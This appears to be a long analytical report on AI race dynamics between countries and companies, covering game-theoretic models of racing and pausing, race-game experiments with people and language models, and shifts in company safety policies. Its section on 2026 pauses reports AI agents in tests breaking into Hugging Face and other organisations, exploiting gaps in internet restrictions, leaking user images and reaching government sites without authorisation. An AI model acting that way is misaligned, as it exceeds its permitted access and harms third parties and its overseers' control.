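The example sets W at 1, which assumes the loser would be at the winner's mercy. Writers on AI call this a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would give a country one.

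Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly and stopped a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If it increased military power gradually, as electricity and the steam engine did, other countries could develop their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader's project was finished. Rendall and colleagues cite the objection that countermeasures could preserve a rival's ability to retaliate, which comes from the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

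Nobody can test these claims, since no such system exists. But the incentives can change even if a government doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. If W is 0.7 in the example with equal rivals, the thresholds fall from 1.2 and 4.7 to about 0.6 and 3.0. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and otherwise expects winning to bring only a modest benefit (W = 0.2). The average W is then 0.44, and a mutual pause is stable even if a catastrophe is no worse than total defeat.

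Doubts that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage weaken the case for rushing to build it, but they would not end the economic and military competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count that competition as a race to AGI.

### Does racing create its own dangers?

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that this makes racing more dangerous. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. A project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide.

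Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out war. Suppose that in the example with equal rivals, a country that races alone also risks a war as bad as losing control of AI. At C = 1, where the countries otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, a 2% risk of war is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely.

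Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a system that could defeat a nuclear superpower would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. Their argument shows how much a country could lose, but they take no position on how likely the loss is. A government could believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and still be confident that its own engineers could control it.

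Their other warning is that superintelligence could give its controllers dictatorial power at home. That gives citizens a strong reason to oppose a race, but it is a weaker reason for the officials who would gain that power, and who might be the ones deciding whether to race.

### When the race has already begun

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion: the fear of catastrophe may not slow a race at all. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the country gains its full value, V. Otherwise both countries lose D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

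First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 50, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 200. The first country to deploy expects to lose 10, and the second expects to lose 40. Each therefore tries to go first, although both expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With I, π and D at these values, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to V = 112.5.

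This result assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10. The same payoffs would therefore produce a trust game if the countries could still choose whether to start. Tan himself notes that he models a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, while Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation when they accumulate along the way.

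Tan also disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what one careful country can achieve. In Tan's model, waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival deploys an equally risky system anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses may still win, and then there is no catastrophe, so a high enough C can make pausing the better choice even when the rival is certain to race. This second model fits better if a careful country could still finish first, as a leader with a long enough head start might.

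Tan's result gets worse if each country thinks its own system would be safer. Suppose a country believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 200, the 10-point lower risk of catastrophe adds 20 to the value of going first. That is twice the cost of deploying, so the country would want to go first even if AGI had no economic value. Both countries can believe that their own AGI is safer, although at most one of them can be right.

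One of Tan's remedies is to share the value of AGI. In the example, if the second country were guaranteed 44% of it, neither would gain by going first until AGI was valuable enough to justify the risk to both. But a winner with a decisive military advantage could break its promise. A promise to share is therefore most credible when winning would not bring such an advantage, which is also when countries have less reason to race.

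### What governments believe

A government bases its decisions on the risk it perceives, which may be very different from the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that governments have become more worried. They cite a 2023 open letter from the institute that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety.

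Most of this evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues describe the current American government differently, as seeking "global AI dominance" and having shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be controllable. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI of Roussel and colleagues' paper, says that whether the conditions for a moratorium exist today is "a separate question".

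Some officials may doubt that a catastrophe is possible. Suppose a lone racer still wins 75% of the time against an equal rival, but a government thinks racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%. That government will race whatever its rival does unless C is above about 32, and it will pause against a racing rival only if C is above 98. A government that imagines a severe but survivable accident will therefore probably race, while one that takes human extinction seriously might not.

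Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Disbelief has one advantage, since a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to start a war to prevent it.

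If the two governments disagree about the danger, the less worried one can draw the other into a race, as in the simple payoff table with a shared danger. In the example with equal rivals, this happens if one government estimates C at 1 and the other at 3. But a government that estimates C at 6 pauses even if its rival races.

A serious but survivable AI accident could change these beliefs. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it could raise C enough for both countries to pause. But Tan expects it to have little effect unless governments also change what the winner gains or what an unsafe developer must pay. He thinks the accident could even speed up the race if each country blamed the other's carelessness.

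## When can two rivals hold each other to a slower pace?

Two rivals competing over several years can each slow down on condition that the other does, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a preprint by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when that threat is enough to keep both slow. It models two companies that care only about their own profits, with no government or treaty that restrains them.

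### Two companies and a moving threshold

Each company sets its speed between 0 and 1, and the safety threshold rises at a rate g. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits has a hazard rate of λ. The follower's capability doesn't add to the danger. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

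A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. The example below uses illustrative values, where α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, and the companies discount future profits at a rate r of 3. The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

Suppose both companies start level and on the threshold. If both pace at speed 0.5, profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and there is no hazard. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 until disaster strikes. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r + λ − x), so pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). The two are equal when λ is 0.5, which is the extra growth that racing brings:

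(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435. A company that starts racing gets at least that much whatever its rival does, so no threat can make it settle for 0.400. (The proof that the companies must then race all the time, rather than merely fail to pace forever, needs a discount rate above 4.7 in this example.)

The second cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to 0.5, its own progress adds 1 to its growth rate and the rival's progress takes 1 away, so its profit stops growing. It avoids the hazard, but gives up a growth rate of 1:

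(1 − g)α = 0.5 × 2 = 1

Slowing down alone therefore reduces growth twice as much as slowing down together. When the rival also slows, it takes less profit away, which reduces the loss by (1 − g)β, or 0.5.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Only racing can last |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
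| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The fourth column covers the case where the lead is so large that the rival never catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, the companies are in a trust game. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader would rather slow down even if its rival never did.

The last result depends on a test stricter than Nash equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* requires a strategy to be the best choice in every position the companies could reach, including one where a company is ahead. Always racing fails that test when the hazard is above 1. Racing from a level start is still a Nash equilibrium at any hazard. If two companies are exactly level and both are racing, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the other would still push the frontier forward.

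### Why the leader cannot do it alone

In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold, but racing is worth as much as it would be at a constant hazard of 0.9. If the leader keeps racing, it gets 0.345. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. If the rival then starts pacing too, the leader gets 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to join in and gets only 0.340, having given up its whole lead for a short period of safety.

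In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, one company's credible commitment is enough to slow its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's restraint helps only if the rival will stop racing once it has caught up.

The pacing strategy in the model is demanding for the leader, which must wait while the follower races to draw level. Both then keep pace with the threshold. The follower has no reason to slow down earlier, because it adds no danger while it is behind and slowing down would make the leader wait longer. Applied to the two countries, the strategy would require the United States to let China catch up before either of them began pacing.

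A leader will wait only if its lead is short. With a constant hazard of 0.7 and a leader on the threshold, the model's formulas imply that the leader waits if its rival can catch up within about 0.2 time units, and otherwise races forever. How far safety has fallen behind also matters. Two level companies already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and at the same hazard they will do so only if the pause is shorter than about 0.07 time units. Rivals that could have held each other to a slower pace by starting early may therefore both be unwilling to wait later.

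A different bargain would let the leader stay ahead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

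### The threat of renewed racing

Once the companies are level, each can promise to keep to a slower pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if either speeds up. At a hazard of 0.7, a breach leaves both with 0.370 instead of 0.400, so neither wants to speed up first.

Carrying out the threat also hurts the company that was cheated, but the threat is still credible because racing is the best response to a rival that will race. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium, and the threat of returning to it makes mutual pacing possible. The strategy in which the follower races only until it catches up is more forgiving, since pacing can resume afterwards, and it also works when the hazard is at least 0.5. Above a hazard of 1, the companies don't need a threat, because racing doesn't benefit a company even if its rival would never retaliate.

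The most profitable arrangement isn't always the safest. If the companies are patient enough, each can earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by both staying at it.

### Two kinds of safety progress

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that advances only as fast as safety research gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the hazard cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, only racing could last before, but now pacing can too. At a hazard of 0.7, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

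If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety research also has an opposite effect, because it makes racing less dangerous by keeping the companies closer to the threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that this effect never outweighs the first, provided that the hazard doesn't rise more and more steeply. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

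Safety research could instead make systems above the threshold less likely to cause a disaster. In the example, however, lowering the hazard from 0.7 to 0.3 makes pacing unsustainable. Two companies that had been pacing without any danger would start to race, with a 26% chance of disaster in the first time unit. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation in their model. Research that raises the threshold doesn't have this drawback.

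### What happens when progress is hidden

In the analysis so far, each company sees immediately when the other speeds up. In practice, developers use their newest models internally before they release them. The paper represents this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. It assumes that until a capability is deployed, rivals can't see it and it brings neither profit nor danger.

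A company that secretly races can therefore do so for a lag L before its rival can respond. With a lag of 0.2, it gains a lead of 0.1. If both race at full speed afterwards, the rival can never close that gap, and the cheater's profit is about 10% higher than if the two were level.

At a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival notices at once, 0.387 after a lag of 0.1, and 0.411 after a lag of 0.3. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it survives only if the rival notices within about 0.20 time units. The limit is stricter when the danger is lower:

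| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Transparency matters most in the middle range. Below 0.5, even complete openness would not make pacing last.

The length of these lags in months depends on how long the model's time unit is. If a unit were a year, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks, but the companies would value a dollar of profit a year away at only five cents. If a unit were ten years, they would discount at a more ordinary 30% a year, the hazard would be 7% a year, and they could still hold each other to the slower pace with a lag of two years. Longer secrecy makes cheating more attractive in the model, but its results cannot be used to estimate how quickly real rivals would have to detect cheating.

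A company has a selfish reason to show its unreleased work to outsiders, since this can reassure its rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests an embedded evaluator, such as the independent research group METR, which would follow progress inside the company. A weakness of this argument is its assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment. An internal model could escape control or help build a more dangerous one, and secrecy would then add danger as well as temptation.

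### When stopping is permanent

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), model a harsher case in which each company advances at full speed until it stops, and can never restart. The danger ends once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only a limited distance, though that can be much further than one company would go alone. In one of their examples, a company whose rival never got started would stop at a technology level of about 1.9, while two competitors can go on to about 3.5.

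This changes if each company learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium for both companies. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

Stopping also depends on trust. If each company strongly suspects that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If the suspicion is moderate, the companies may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In this middle range, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because it makes it less risky to keep going while waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Still faster detection makes an immediate stop possible again. A small improvement in monitoring may therefore not help, especially between governments that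 doubt each other's intentions.

### Why information once looked dangerous

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 warning that more information makes a race more dangerous. But the two models differ in what the rivals learn and in what they can do about it.

In the 2013 model, teams learn one another's capabilities and then choose their precautions only once. This information cannot deter a team from cutting precautions, because no one can respond afterward. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company learns during a long contest whether the other has sped up. This information can deter cheating because the companies can retaliate.

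The prize also differs. The 2013 race has a single winner, while the newer model has no finish line and a small lead brings only a little more profit. Armstrong and colleagues did note that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how knowing, or not knowing, about a rival's capability affected a race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States prioritised its own project and put up a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. The rivals had not agreed to hold back in either case, so these examples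 don't show whether openness helps to sustain restraint.

If American officials learned that an unreleased Chinese model was almost level with the best American one, they might race harder. But if the two countries had already begun slowing down under an agreement, the same discovery could show that China was keeping to the agreed pace. This suggests that openness about unreleased models is more likely to help once both sides have started to slow down.

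### From companies to countries

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies, and says only in a footnote that its results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Racing to Ruin* has a similar footnote. Governments have aims besides profit, and some of those aims would make it easier for rivals to keep to a slower pace. The companies in the model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so a government that also considered its citizens' lives would accept less risk.

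Fiercer rivalry can also make pacing easier to sustain, at least when each side can see what the other is doing. If a country benefits from AI mostly by gaining an advantage over the other, β is close to α, and two countries that race side by side gain very little. Raising β from 1 to 1.9 lowers the hazard needed to sustain pacing from 0.5 to 0.05. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 1, so the countries would still need to trust each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity never makes the race safer.

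Pacing is harder when the rivals are unequal. The model gives both sides the same top speed, but China has far less compute. Suppose China's top speed were 0.7. Its threat to race would then be too weak to restrain the United States, which at a hazard of 0.7 would get about 0.417 by racing, even if China responded at full speed, compared with 0.400 if both paced.

The threat to resume racing also works only if a country can act on it before its rival wins. If a few months of hidden progress could produce a decisive system, the rival could cheat and win before the country responded.

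## Has competition weakened safety work in practice?

The models in the last few sections show how competition could lower safety, but not that it has. Researchers have tested a simple version of the race with people and with language models. AI companies' policies and pauses give more direct evidence, though it is harder to interpret.

### People in a race game

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and their main analysis covers 338 people. Each player ran an imaginary company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps.

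Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe development earned 1 and 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasted nine. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback after the race and lose all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table applies these rules to a nine-round race.

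| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Expected points, 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, choosing Unsafe every round is a poor strategy, but a single Unsafe round carries only a 10% chance of a setback and is enough to beat a rival who never responds. Players therefore have an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally at every level of risk.

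Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a separate gambling task to predict who would take risks in the race. The data supported neither prediction. (They added the 10% group later.)

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

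The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival had chosen Safe, the estimates instead link a lead to slightly more risk-taking.

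Domingos and Han warn that they had not planned these analyses and that the patterns may not be causal. Every player also had a rival, and the prize never changed. Without a comparison group developing the same technology alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. And since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, players had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness, a fear that is central to the models of a shared catastrophe.

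### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models and the people in the first experiment played the two-player game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to their rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players and two of the Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

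Falling behind did not have a consistent effect either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%). Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the Unsafe rate.

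It is unclear how well such models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they used. The results provide little evidence about how the companies that built these models would behave in a race.

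### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case of a company loosening a safety commitment is Anthropic's. In 2023 it first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, even if that meant falling behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained the change by saying that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

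Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the old promise with three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
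- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their precautions, and will delay if it needs to.
- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay.

In the first case, Anthropic would behave much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. In the second, it would behave more like the players who copied their rivals. Neither case requires Anthropic to delay when a close competitor is careless, although that is when the danger in the models is greatest. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

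Competition was only part of the reason Anthropic (2026) gave. The company also said that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Some of the strictest security measures might also be impossible for one company. A developer without rivals would have had these problems too, but it could have waited while it solved them without losing ground to competitors.

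The old promise was also weaker than it looked. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still consider the change a broken commitment. He thinks blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the story but "doesn't seem wrong".

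In its policy, Anthropic describes a situation in which one careful company pauses while careless ones continue, and says this "has not yet arisen". The company therefore changed its policy because of competition it expected, and did not claim that it had already lost its position by keeping the old promise.

Earlier changes are more ambiguous. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between its comprehensive risk assessments from three months to six, because frequent tests had left too little time for thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to cover, saying that the risks in question did not require that protection. Both changes reduced the burden on a company trying to move quickly, but both may also have been sensible.

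### Can competition improve safety?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also push companies towards better safety. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

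Some safety work has also gone faster than planned. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is the company's own assessment, and the goal was not binding.

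Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this means Anthropic is running two races at once, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Nobody can observe what other companies would have done without Anthropic, so the evidence cannot show which effect is larger.

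### Weaker pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the four cited conditions that depend on competitors. The index also finds weaknesses that have less to do with rivals. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' approval.

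*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) suggests that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. The White House has since introduced part of a replacement by setting a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

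Competition leaves companies much choice about safety. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI face many of the same rivals, but the index gives Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, and finds no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Whatever explains this difference, such as the founders' views or customers' demands, could also explain changes at a single company over time.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release.

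In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, an agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images, and agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites. The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

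Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Incidents, then, did outweigh competition, but only for weeks at a time. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, between its August and September pauses, and thezvi reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* in early December. The shelved release therefore delayed the next public model by about two months at most.

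OpenAI's leaders say the September pause hurt the company's competitive position, and that they paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). The harm is difficult to check. OpenAI was so short of compute that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan, so pausing training may have freed chips that it needed for customers. Sam Altman also discussed a broader slowdown with staff in September, but wanted rival companies to join in, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

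An incident also gives a company selfish reasons to stop, even if it has no interest in catastrophic risk. Systems that leak users' images or break into other companies can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The pauses after incidents show that companies respond to harm that has already happened, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up its competitive position to prevent a disaster it only expects.

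Anthropic's next delay is better evidence of that. In November, it postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said the training delay was not a response to any incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. It announced these measures 11 days after its stock-market debut, when investors had good reason to want fast growth. But the announcement followed months of incidents at Anthropic and its rivals, which may have made caution easier to justify.

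Figures on the resources given to safety work are scarce. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. These are temporary shifts. Judging whether competition has reduced safety's share of staff and compute over the years would require knowing what that share is in a normal month.

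### American rivals or China?

Anthropic's policy does not distinguish American competitors from Chinese ones, so its promise to delay applies only when it has a lead over all of them. Since its closest rivals are American, they will usually be the reason the promise does not apply. China would matter for this clause only if Anthropic first pulled well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

The length of the pauses also suggests that domestic rivals matter more than Chinese ones for everyday decisions. A six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a third of an American lead of four to eight months over China. But the best American models are so closely matched that a company could lose first place at home during the same delay.

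Companies mention foreign rivals more when they discuss longer pauses. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed in 2026 the option of a slowdown or pause, but neither offered to go first. Both would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

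These statements show how companies justify their choices, which may not be what motivates them.

Separating the effects of Chinese competition from those of competition among American companies would require a case in which only one of them changed. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 comes closest, because it suddenly made the American lead look smaller. But American companies were also racing one another to release reasoning models at the time, so even a clear reduction in their testing over the following months could have come from either rivalry.

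### Safety at Chinese companies

The *AI Safety Index* lets outsiders compare companies in both countries. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents. The maximum score is 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− |
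| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | C− | D− |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three Chinese companies score well below the three American leaders, but two of them score above xAI. On current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and incident handling, Z.ai and Alibaba also beat Meta. All three Chinese companies fail in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside evaluations before release. They also fail in existential safety, which covers strategy and research for preventing the most extreme risks, but so do Meta, xAI and Mistral.

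None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. The reviewers credit Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers and building some safety research into its products. They credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and criticises leaving catastrophic risk entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

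That criticism is debatable. A company can rewrite its own framework, as four American companies have done, but it cannot cancel a legal duty such as China's security assessment of public chatbots. However, Chinese authorities have mainly used that assessment to control content and protect data, so a model could pass without anyone testing whether it helps build a weapon or evades human control.

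The index measures openness as well as safety. A company's score depends partly on whether it answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which Z.ai did and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. The institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence.

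It is harder to tell whether competition has made Chinese companies less careful. Between the winter and summer editions, Z.ai fell from a D to a D− and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba stayed at a D−. The summer edition added indicators on incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline. These companies also have no published frameworks, so outsiders have no written promises to check for backsliding.

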